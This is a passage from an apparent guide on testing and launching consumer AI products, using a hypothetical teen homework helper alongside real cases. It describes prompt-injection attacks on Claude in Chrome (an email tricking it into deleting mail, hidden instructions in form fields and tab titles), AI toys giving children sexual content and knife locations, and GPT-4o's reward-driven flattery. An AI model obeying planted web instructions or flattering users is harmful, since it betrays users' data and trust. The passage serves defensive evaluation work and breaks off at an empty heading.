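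Published results can also be wrong. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised its health scores for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the original tests. A company that had copied the old scores into its launch file would miss the correction unless it knew their source. The study helper's record should give the dated model version, the settings, whether filters were on, and the date of the card. If the card doesn't identify the version, the company should ask the developer before relying on the card.

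### Deciding which results still apply

*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, makes the company that trains an openly released model mainly responsible for general safety and misuse tests, with application developers in a supporting role. It leaves safety measures for a particular use to application developers and anyone who adapts the model. This division is reasonable, and it also suits a model sold through an API, because the company that trains the model can't test a product it hasn't seen.

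For the study helper, the comparison might look like this:

| What differs from the developer's tests | Possible harm | Earlier results | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the weights | Help with weapons or hacking | Reuse the capability tests | Check that the filters receive every message |
| Users are 13 to 17 | Harmful answers about self-harm, dieting, sex or drugs | Reuse in part, if the developer tested for under-18s | Scripted conversations in the finished app |
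| Tutor instructions | Too few refusals, or too many | Don't reuse | The same prompts with and without the instructions |
| Photographed homework | Filters miss text inside an image | Reuse in part | The scripted prompts again, as photographs |
| Web search | Prompt injection, unsuitable pages | Don't reuse, unless the search tool is the same | Web pages containing hostile instructions |
| Memory | Private details resurface, or warning signs go unnoticed across several days | Don't reuse | Linked sessions with one simulated student |
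| Long homework sessions | Weaker refusals, emotional reliance | Reuse in part, if the developer tested long conversations | Simulated conversations of 100 messages or more |

The company saves the most work by relying on the developer's weapons tests (first row). It has no biologists and couldn't repeat those tests properly, and building the model into a homework app doesn't make it better at biology.

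The second row is harder to judge. In August 2026 OpenAI published its first dedicated tests for users under 18, covering self-harm, eating disorders, age-restricted goods, violence and sexual content. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did about as well overall as the GPT-5.5 versions OpenAI compared them with. But OpenAI says its teen protections depend partly on the model's behavior and partly on ChatGPT features, such as break reminders and parental controls. The study helper's maker should assume that the API provides none of those features.

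The model also needs some reason to think a user is a teenager before it applies its stricter rules for teenagers. ChatGPT moves people into a separate version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its automated systems can make mistakes. For the study helper, the company can state in the model's instructions that every user is a teenager. It should check that this works by running the same prompts with and without that line.

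Some harms come from two differences together. If the helper has both memory and web access, text on a hostile web page might cause it to put a student's private details into a web address and send them to a stranger. Either feature alone carries less of this risk, because a helper without memory has little to reveal and one without web access has fewer ways to leak what it has stored. The company should therefore test search with a full memory, even if it has already tested each feature separately.

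A company can also reuse safeguards from an earlier product and add to them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for the user, it started with the controls from Operator, an earlier browsing preview, and added more (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

### Pass marks and the number of trials

To set a pass mark, the company should first decide how many failures it could accept after launch. Suppose 10,000 of the study helper's two million monthly conversations involve self-harm. If it failed to show a crisis message in one of every 1,000 of these, about ten students a month would not see one. The company might decide that ten is too many and add a separate filter that shows the message whatever the model writes.

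Testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. For other numbers of trials without a failure, three divided by the number of trials is a good approximation of the upper limit on the failure rate, so 300 such trials support only a rate below about 1 in 100.

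If one trial fails, the company needs about 4,740 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. It should decide beforehand how many trials it will run and how it will respond to a failure. Otherwise the team can keep adding trials until the figure looks good.

Running one script ten times doesn't give ten independent trials, because a model that handles it well once will probably do so again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per script and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With 300 scripts, ten runs each and a ρ of 0.3, the company's 3,000 trials count as about 810 independent trials. If none failed, they would support a failure rate below about 1 in 270. Writing more scripts would help the company more than repeating the existing ones.

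A company comparing two versions of the product needs about 1,140 trials of each to tell a 2% failure rate from a 4% one. That many trials gives it an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two versions fail at the same rate. Using the same prompts for both versions can somewhat reduce the number of trials needed.

With fewer trials, even large differences can be inconclusive. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 answers from each of three chatbots to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was far less urgent than it should have been in two answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in five and Grok 4.1 in eight. Grok's count was four times ChatGPT's, but differences this large would arise by chance about one time in six (P = 0.165). A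 company choosing a model for the study helper should not use these counts to rank the three.

The study helper also needs a limit on unnecessary refusals. If the company sets a pass mark only for harmful answers, the easiest way to meet it is to refuse almost everything. A student writing a biology essay on anorexia has a good reason to ask about it, and she will learn to ignore the crisis line message if the helper shows it every time.

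Someone must have the power to stop the launch if the product fails a test. OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results for o3 and o4-mini and concluded that neither model reached the High threshold. An education company is unlikely to have such a group, but it could give its head of child protection the power to stop the launch and let only the board overrule her, in writing. Her pay should not depend on the launch date. The company should also bar the product team from changing a pass mark after seeing the results, or at least require the team to explain the change to her.

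### Anthropic's tests of Claude in the browser

A new tool can create risks that earlier tests did not cover. Claude in Chrome, originally called Claude for Chrome, is an extension that lets Anthropic's model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms using the customer's logins. Anthropic already had a "computer use" feature, which let Claude work from screenshots, but it tested the extension separately and has published results at three stages of the release.

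Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test with 123 cases based on 29 kinds of attack. Testers let Claude act without asking for permission, as a customer could choose to do. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that the company's security team wanted messages deleted, and Claude deleted the user's email without checking. Better instructions, blocked categories of websites and other measures reduced the rate to 11.2%.

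Anthropic also looked for attacks that only a browser makes possible, such as instructions in an invisible form field, a web address or a tab title. The new safeguards reduced the success rate of four such types of attack from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic did not give the number of trials. There could have been as few as 14, since five successes in 14 trials is 35.7%, and no successes in 14 trials would be compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. Anthropic may well have run many more, but without the number, readers can't tell how far above 0% the true rate could be.

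The pilot was open to 1,000 paying subscribers, and by default Claude asked users before taking risky actions such as making a purchase. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it could be wise to release such a product without complete protection. His standard is probably too strict for a pilot in which users can still refuse an action, but it is reasonable for a product that acts on its own while connected to someone's email. Anthropic had said only that it wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, so outsiders had no specific figure to hold it to.

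In November 2025 Anthropic reported results against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, a new model, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Each figure came from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, enough to show that the improved safeguards reduced successful attacks. Anthropic then opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan, while warning that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 75%.

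Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) reports that no attack in the first test still worked against the company's newest models, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

| Test | Configuration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 cases | Without new safeguards | 23.6% |
| | With new safeguards | 11.2% |
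| November 2025: automated attacker | Opus 4.5 alone | 8.0% |
| | Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| 2026: professional red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5 alone | 17.6% |
| | Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| | Opus 5 alone | 3.8% |
| | Opus 5 with current safeguards | 0% |
| | Fable 5 with current safeguards | 0.3% |

Attacks on Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 succeeded 1.4% of the time in one test and 16.7% in the other. Better attacks probably account for most of the difference, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Anthropic had also changed its grading method and the model's reasoning setting. A company that relied on the 1.4% figure when building a product would have had much less protection against a skilled attacker than it seemed to have. Anthropic gives a rate of under 0.08% for a later model, Opus 4.8, on a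 support page, but the same caution applies because that test also used known techniques.

The current safeguards include detectors that scan web content for hidden instructions and a classifier that compares each action with what the user asked for. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. It did not publish the number of attacks, so the 0% could mean a rate below 1 in 100 or below 1 in 10,000. Anthropic also relied on these results to let Claude take actions that Claude judges safe without asking each time. Customers can switch this off, but many won't, so the remaining failures may now do more damage before anyone notices.

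Anthropic reported in November that human researchers were consistently better than automated systems at finding new kinds of attack. Software is better at repeating known attacks thousands of times, which is needed to measure reliably how often they succeed. The company building the study helper could therefore have a few experienced red-teamers spend a week planting instructions in worksheets and web pages, then turn the attacks that worked into automated tests and run them after every update.

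### Long conversations

A teenager revising for an exam may exchange hundreds of messages with the helper in an evening, but many safety tests consist of one message and one answer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then many messages later give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI said it had learned this over time, but did not publish how often it happens.

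OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that new training had improved the rate of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, in tests using long conversations where the danger became clear only gradually. But OpenAI didn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and a product company would make very different decisions in the two cases.

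OpenAI also tested risks spread across separate conversations. It gave ChatGPT short notes about serious warning signs from earlier chats. On GPT-5.5 Instant, this improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes are part of ChatGPT, so a company using the API would probably have to build something similar. The study helper's ordinary memory might keep "finds fractions difficult" and discard "said she can't see the point of anything", because the company designed it to help with schoolwork.

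By August 2026 OpenAI was testing with simulated users whose messages changed in response to the model's replies. This is better than a fixed script, which sends the same next message whatever the model writes. OpenAI graded every reply and reported the percentage that followed its rules, which can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 99% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 replies still has about a 40% chance of containing at least one bad one. The study helper's maker should also measure the share of conversations with any serious failure.

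In these simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol did statistically significantly worse on self-harm than the model it was replacing. OpenAI had also tested the new model with real users and seen no increase in undesirable responses. It launched the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy between the two results. Both results can be right. When it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI explained that its offline tests often began with long conversations in which an earlier model had already behaved badly. A model might have become worse at handling these conversations without any visible change in the overall rate of undesirable responses.

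OpenAI's decision may have been reasonable, but it would have been easier to defend if the company had published beforehand what it would do if the two kinds of test disagreed. For a product aimed at teenagers, a sensible rule would be to delay the launch until someone had read the failed conversations and explained why they failed.

The study helper needs long tests built around homework. In one, a simulated student could ask about calories for a nutrition project, then about how long people can fast, and mention an hour later that she hasn't eaten since yesterday. Each question might be acceptable by itself. Testers would check whether the helper changed its answers once the pattern was clear, whether it pointed her to an adult she trusted, and whether it still did so the next day.

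### Testing the finished product

OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a separate health section of ChatGPT, to a limited group in January 2026 and a redesigned version to adults across the United States in July. People can connect their medical records and Apple Health data, which ChatGPT uses in its answers. For the launch, OpenAI combined earlier tests of the model with new tests of the product.

The earlier tests were extensive. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that physicians had compared answers from the company's models with answers written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Across 3,500 responses, the reviewers rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant higher and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) added that every GPT-5.6 model had scored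 higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult medical tasks.

OpenAI wrote that physicians had "extensively tested" the product with connected health data before release, but it did not give the number of physicians, the number of conversations, or the failure rate. The published evidence is therefore strongest for the model and weakest for the connected records, which were the reason for the launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free users had at launch. The new models scored better on HealthBench, but OpenAI did not report that physicians had repeated the tests with connected records.

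Outside researchers had already shown why such tests matter. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the January version of ChatGPT Health 30 medical scenarios and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. Each scenario came in two forms, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers also varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. They collected 960 responses.

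It chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. But those responses covered only two emergencies, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the asthma case accounted for 28 of the errors. It made no such error in another 128 responses about four classic emergencies, including stroke. The headline figure of 52% is therefore good evidence of a problem with asthma cases like this one, but weak evidence about emergencies in general.

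The researchers' findings about the crisis-line banner are more worrying. One invented patient said he had thought about an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger. The July version is designed to bring laboratory results into ordinary conversations, so OpenAI should have made it a priority to test the banner with records connected. It may have done so, but the launch post contains no result from such a test.

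According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI objected that the study relied on a single prompt, while people are supposed to use ChatGPT Health in conversations with follow-up questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this objection. The original study's prompts had told the chatbot to answer with a letter, use only the information given and ask no questions. In a first experiment with an asthma case, three of five models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of trials when they had to choose a letter, but in all 25 trials when they could answer in their own words. The other two recommended it in every trial in both formats.

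In their second experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original 60 cases through six models. Answers in the models' own words were slightly less accurate than answers to the original prompt, at 78.7% against 81.8%. For the emergencies, the free answers recommended care that was not urgent enough in 50% of cases, compared with 17% in the original format. All of these errors were recommendations to see someone the same day, which the grading scale counted as less than an emergency. The researchers could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

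OpenAI was right that the format affects a model's results, but a more natural format doesn't reliably improve them. The reply by Fraile Navarro and colleagues also doesn't test the crisis banner. The banner is part of ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region, so they tested models through the API.

For the study helper, this means testing through the app itself, with the screen a student would see. The company can use another model to grade most of the conversations, but people should check a sample, since the two grading models in the second experiment disagreed on 11.5% of the free answers. The company should also let outsiders test the helper before launch. Its own staff know where the product is likely to break, but they may overlook uses they don't expect. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard researcher who was not involved in the triage study, argued that independent evaluation "should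 be routine, not optional", according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). A small company could hire two or three adolescent mental health clinicians for a few days to try the crisis messages in every combination of features.

### From scripts to real users

Even good test scripts tend to be too tidy. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that the patients in the triage study gave exact times and counted their doses of medicine, while real patients describe sensations vaguely, mix up symptoms and worry about the wrong thing. An adult writing as a fourteen-year-old will also be too tidy, because real students misspell words, make jokes about dying and paste in half a worksheet without a question. Models also sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

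The study helper's maker could make its tests more realistic by replaying old conversations, as OpenAI's researchers did with ChatGPT. If the maker already runs a tutoring service with human tutors, it could remove identifying details from past chats and have the helper answer the students' questions. It would need to complete its data protection assessment first. Those students were also talking to a person, so they may have confided different things than they would to an AI.

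After scripted tests, a limited release can reveal uses that the scripts missed. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its browser pilot, since it could not reproduce the range of requests people make or sites they visit. OpenAI learned from its first health release that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside the dedicated section. It then let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. A change like this can make earlier tests out of date, because OpenAI now had to consider a food allergy mentioned in a chat about recipes as well as questions about blood tests.

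The study helper could start with 300 students at two schools, with their parents' consent and a member of staff reading flagged conversations every day. If each student had 20 conversations in a month, the company would have 6,000. It could learn how long sessions last, whether students treat the helper as a friend, and how often the helper refuses ordinary homework. But at the rate assumed earlier, only about 30 of those conversations would involve self-harm. If the crisis message appeared in all 30, that would only support a failure rate below about 1 in 10, and the company wanted 1 in 1,000. Even if the pilot showed no failures, the company would still need its 3,000 scripted trials to test for that harm.

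## How such products have failed, and what to watch after launch

AI toys are probably the clearest case of released models failing in new consumer products. A typical one is a stuffed animal or small robot that sends a child's words over the internet to a commercial language model and plays the reply aloud. Unlike older talking toys, which played prewritten lines, an AI toy generates a new answer each time, so the toy company can't review every possible answer in advance.

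### Kumma and the toy tests of 2025

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reports on dangerous toys every year and first included AI chatbot toys in November 2025. For that report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys and fully tested three, because the fourth kept losing its connection. Curio markets Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to Elon Musk's chatbot, for ages 3 to 12. Miko 3, a robot with a screen, is for ages 5 to 10. The third toy, Kumma, was a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, which gave no age range. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose another model on a web page.

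The researchers asked about sex, drugs, violence, religion and dangerous household objects, and told the toys they wanted to stop playing. All three toys mostly avoided mature topics in short exchanges, but in sessions of ten minutes to an hour, Kumma, running on GPT-4o, discussed sexual practices in detail. The researchers brought up the subject, but the bear introduced new ideas, including role play between parents and children. It also suggested where to find knives, pills and matches. When the researchers switched it to a model from Mistral, a French developer, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match and warned that matches were for grown-ups.

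Grok and Miko 3 did better on content, although Miko 3 also gave likely places to find matches. Miko 3 usually kept nothing from one prompt to the next, which may have helped because nobody could lead it gradually towards a forbidden topic. Another fault was that it started a music video when a researcher wanted to go and play with friends.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy withdrew its AI toys and began a safety audit. Bacon (2025) reports in *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?* that the toys were back on sale by the end of November, after what the company called "a rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules". Futurism found that Kumma's web page offered GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model. When PIRG tried Kumma again in December,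 the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes.

Most of the harm seems to have come from the product and the users it reached. GPT-4o's answer to a question about sex may be suitable for an adult but not for a five-year-old. OpenAI told PIRG that it does not permit anyone under 13 to use its models, yet it let FoloToy put one in a teddy bear. The model partly contributed too, since OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. But models from two developers gave unsuitable answers in the same bear, which suggests that FoloToy had not added enough safeguards of its own to either.

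FoloToy could have caught this by having a few adults talk to the bear for an hour each, which is roughly what PIRG did. R.J. Cross, who oversaw PIRG's tests, said toy companies could have "easily spotted" many of the problems if they had looked harder, according to Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. FoloToy's quick repair supports her claim. But outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from new safeguards rather than a new model. The December result also covers only the faults PIRG had already found.

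OpenAI had told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations and gives developers tools to detect harmful content. But it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its report, so its own monitoring had apparently not led it to act. After another PIRG report in March 2026, OpenAI repeated that it uses classifiers and enforces its rules on developers. Cross replied that it made no sense for companies without a child-safe chatbot to give access to "anyone with a credit card", according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. A developer with many thousands of API customers can't test every product, so a toy maker shouldn't count on its supplier to notice a problem first.

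### What changed in 2026

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that Kumma and Miko 3 had improved. But two toys sold for ages three and up, GoLabs' AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the $120 panda also gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. The bunny had also failed the year before, so Alilo had a year's public warning.

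In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, Cross said the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. The panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and turning it off and on did not restore its safeguards. A teenager could therefore weaken the panda's safeguards one evening and leave the toy that way for a younger sister.

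This failure depends on long-term memory and on more than one person using the same toy. Testing the model alone, or the toy with an empty memory, would miss it. GoLabs could have found it by having one person test the panda's limits for an hour and another play with it the next day.

The number of toys that failed depends on the definition of failure. National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety* mentions two toys that gave instructions on finding dangerous household items. ConsumerAffairs adds a third, the Ebloma ILY Yeti. Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao* cites a Maryland PIRG representative as saying that all seven toys gave possible locations for items such as matches, knives, bleach and batteries. These accounts may not conflict, because saying that batteries are in a drawer is much less serious than listing ten places to find a knife.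 A company needs to decide what counts as a failure before comparing this year's toy with last year's.

Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the toys PIRG had flagged. Giella (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys. According to Fairplay, the products Amazon removed included toys from Miko and Curio, whose earlier toys had done relatively well on content. According to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*, New York has enacted a five-year ban on selling toys with AI chatbots, and California a four-year moratorium on toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. Even a toy maker with good results may therefore lose customers because of its competitors' failures.

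### How common are these failures?

The toy tests show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen at home. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested three toys and rated 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children. In the organisation's poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concluded that the actual rate was much higher than that.

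That may be true, but neither figure measures how often the toys fail in ordinary play. The researchers included questions meant to probe sensitive subjects, so their percentage depends partly on what they asked. The poll counts parents rather than answers, and parents miss most of what a toy says. Suppose a toy gives an unsuitable answer once in 1,000 replies and each child hears 1,500 replies in a month. About 78% of children would hear at least one unsuitable answer. If each parent overheard 40 replies, only about 4% of parents would hear one. The poll result is therefore consistent with unsuitable answers being rare and most children still hearing one.

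Watching children play with a toy also reveals different problems from trying to provoke it. In March 2026 a University of Cambridge team published the first study to observe a group of children with a commercial AI toy, Curio's Gabbo. According to an *Ars Technica* article reposted on SoylentNews, Gabbo didn't talk about drugs, but it had trouble taking turns, which interrupted the children's games. One girl told it that she loved it. A filter for forbidden words would not address either problem.

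Better figures would require reports from companies. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) found a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots.

### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within days, people published conversations in which it had become hostile or declared its love for them. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and then capped sessions at five questions. In March it disclosed that Bing had been using an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released under that name when the chatbot launched.

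The model had not been used publicly before, so the case is not evidence of whether a company can rely on a model's earlier public use. It does show what can happen when people talk to a product for much longer than its designers expect. The model produced the bad replies, but Microsoft's product let the conversations continue. Two-hour test sessions would probably have exposed the problem, and the limit Microsoft soon placed on questions shows that it could have changed the product without waiting for a better model.

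### The GPT-4o flattery update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions, behavior OpenAI calls sycophancy. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Memory made the effect worse in some cases.

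OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI was already researching problems related to sycophancy, but had no launch test for it. It launched the update based on the users' positive signals despite the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

The company had rewarded the model partly for answers that people liked, then judged the trial partly by whether people liked the answers. A flattering model was likely to do well in both the training and the trial. Testers could have found the problem simply by giving the old and new versions the same bad plans, such as stopping a prescribed medicine without telling a doctor, and comparing how often each version approved.

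In this case the main fault was in the model, which OpenAI had changed after its release. The company's years of experience with ChatGPT did not prevent the fault. The way people used the product made the consequences more serious, because many had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI said it had paid too little attention to this use.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when trial users like the model. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations.

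OpenAI added ChatGPT Health to its existing chatbot in January 2026. The model could discuss a patient's suicidal thoughts, but the product's own safeguard, a crisis banner, disappeared when researchers added normal laboratory results. OpenAI could have found this failure by sending the same message with and without medical records attached.

### What to record

A company can't investigate a failure unless it knows what was running at the time. For each conversation, it should record the dated model version, the version of its own instructions, the filters and tools in use, whether memory was on, and the user's age group. For example, Kumma's sexual answers came from GPT-4o and its match-lighting steps came from Mistral's model, but OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) mentions both when explaining why OpenAI suspended FoloToy. If FoloToy's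 logs did not include the model, its engineers could also have wrongly linked the match-lighting steps to OpenAI.

The company should also record refusals, crisis messages, complaints and how far into a conversation each failure occurred. If failures cluster after 20 minutes, for example, the product may need to limit the length of conversations or start a new one. An overall failure rate would not show this pattern.

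Recording everything children say would add a privacy risk. In Common Sense Media's poll, 42% of parents wanted AI toys to save no data. A reasonable compromise is to keep version numbers and counts for every conversation, but to keep text only from flagged conversations and a small random sample, and to delete that text after a short period. The random sample matters because the flagging software will miss some conversations. The data protection assessment needs to cover this logging too.

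### When to roll back

For some failures, one confirmed case is enough reason to switch off the chatbot. If a toy discusses sex with a child, its maker should do so immediately and work out the failure rate later. For less certain problems, the company should decide before launch on the limit at which it will act.

In the example of the study helper for teenagers, with 10,000 conversations a month involving self-harm and an accepted failure rate of one missing crisis message in 1,000, the company would expect about one missing message every three days. It might decide to roll back an update if three or more are missing in one day, which would happen by chance about once in 200 days. If an update raised the failure rate to 1 in 100, the company would have about a 65% chance of detecting the change on the first day and an 88% chance of detecting it within two days.

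Some warning signs are qualitative. The expert testers' unease about GPT-4o turned out to be better evidence than the users' ratings. If an experienced tester suspects a problem, a product company should let them delay the update at least until someone has checked. It should also be careful with apparently good news. If students suddenly spend twice as long with the study helper, it may have become more useful, or it may have started discouraging them from leaving, as Miko 3 did.

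A company also needs to be able to roll back a model update that causes harm. OpenAI watched the GPT-4o update for two days, changed ChatGPT's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A company that depends on an API may find that the developer has retired the old version, or may lose access altogether, as FoloToy did. Miko's newer design has a sensible fallback that lets parents switch off the chatbot and keep the preloaded games and stories.

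Restoring the previous model after a bad update may not be enough if the product has memory. The toy panda's safeguards stayed weak after a restart because the toy kept the earlier conversations. The company should also delete or quarantine whatever the product stored while the update was live.

### How to stage a release

Companies often release a product to 1% of users first and add more every few days, but this can reveal very little about rare harms. With 1% of its users, the study helper would have about 100 conversations involving self-harm in a month. If it failed in 1 of every 100 such conversations, the company would need about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That would take three months with 1% of users, or nine days with 10%. The company should therefore decide when to expand by counting relevant conversations rather than days, and use scripted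 tests for failures too rare to appear.

Releasing a product in small stages also fails if nobody measures the right thing. OpenAI tried the flattering GPT-4o on a small group first, but a longer trial with the same measures might only have made the company more confident in it.

### Which changes restart the assessment

A toy can change after a family buys it. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that the AI bear parents buy in November may be different by February. Kumma offered a new generation of OpenAI models within weeks of the first report. A company can change the model or add a feature without changing the packaging, so it has to decide in advance which changes require retesting.

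| Change after launch | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Everyday safety and long conversations in the finished product, plus a check of the developer's new results on catastrophic misuse |
| New instructions or personality | Refusals, flattery, and how the product responds when someone wants to stop |
| New tool, such as web search | What the tool lets the product do, including prompt injection with memory switched on |
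| New or longer memory | Linked sessions over several days, with different people using the same device |
| Younger users, or a new language | New scripts for that group, age settings, and the data protection assessment |
| A safeguard removed or moved | The harm it was supposed to reduce, as when Snap moved My AI's privacy warning |
| People using the product in an unexpected way | Scripts based on that use, even if the company has changed nothing |

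The company should test changes together if it releases them together, because OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had looked fine individually. After every edit, it can automatically run a few hundred fixed prompts and some long simulated conversations. It doesn't need to repeat the whole assessment after correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions. It should also run the same automatic tests daily, even when it has changed nothing, because the model's developer may have changed something without telling it.

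## What to publish, when, and what to withhold

When a company launches a consumer product without a safety report, outsiders usually can't tell whether it did no new testing, tested the product and kept the results private, or decided that an earlier report on the model was enough.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used AI agents. The researchers wrote "none found" when they could find no public information, and "none" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of 30 sent substantive comments. An entry of "none found" for safety testing therefore doesn't establish that the company did no testing.

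The difference matters because it changes what people should do next.

| What the company did | What a customer can do | What another company building on the product can do | What a regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new testing | Wait, or keep it away from children | Run the missing tests itself | Check whether the law required an assessment |
| Tested but did not publish | Ask for the results | Demand the results in its contract | Order the company to produce them, if the law allows |
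| Relied on an earlier report | Read that report | Compare the report with its own product | Examine the reasons for relying on it |

Relying on an earlier report amounts to doing nothing unless someone compared the report with the new product. The best evidence of that comparison is a dated note of who made it and what differences they found. If nobody can produce such a note, the company probably assumed that the old tests were enough.

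OpenAI at least said publicly, in its posts about GPT-4.1, that it was relying on earlier work. Outsiders still can't tell which row of the table applies to the original ChatGPT.

### The case for publishing

Outsiders can find mistakes in published work, which sometimes helps the company as well as its critics. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could check the first triage study of ChatGPT Health because they had its 60 cases and its prompts. Nobody could check the tests by OpenAI's own physicians in the same way, because OpenAI had not published the cases.

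Customers can also make better choices if the report describes the product they are buying. If FoloToy had published the length of its test conversations with the Kumma teddy bear, a parent could have seen whether they lasted two minutes or an hour, a difference that PIRG's researchers found mattered a great deal.

The argument that persuades me least, at least for small companies, would be reputation, but accountability is a better one.

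If a company publishes its pass marks and names the person who approved the launch, outsiders can later judge the decision by what that person knew at the time. Otherwise, people tend to debate the decision only after something goes wrong, when everyone has to rely on memory.

Published tests can still be poor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 large developers reported a wide range of evaluations but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them.

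### The case for withholding

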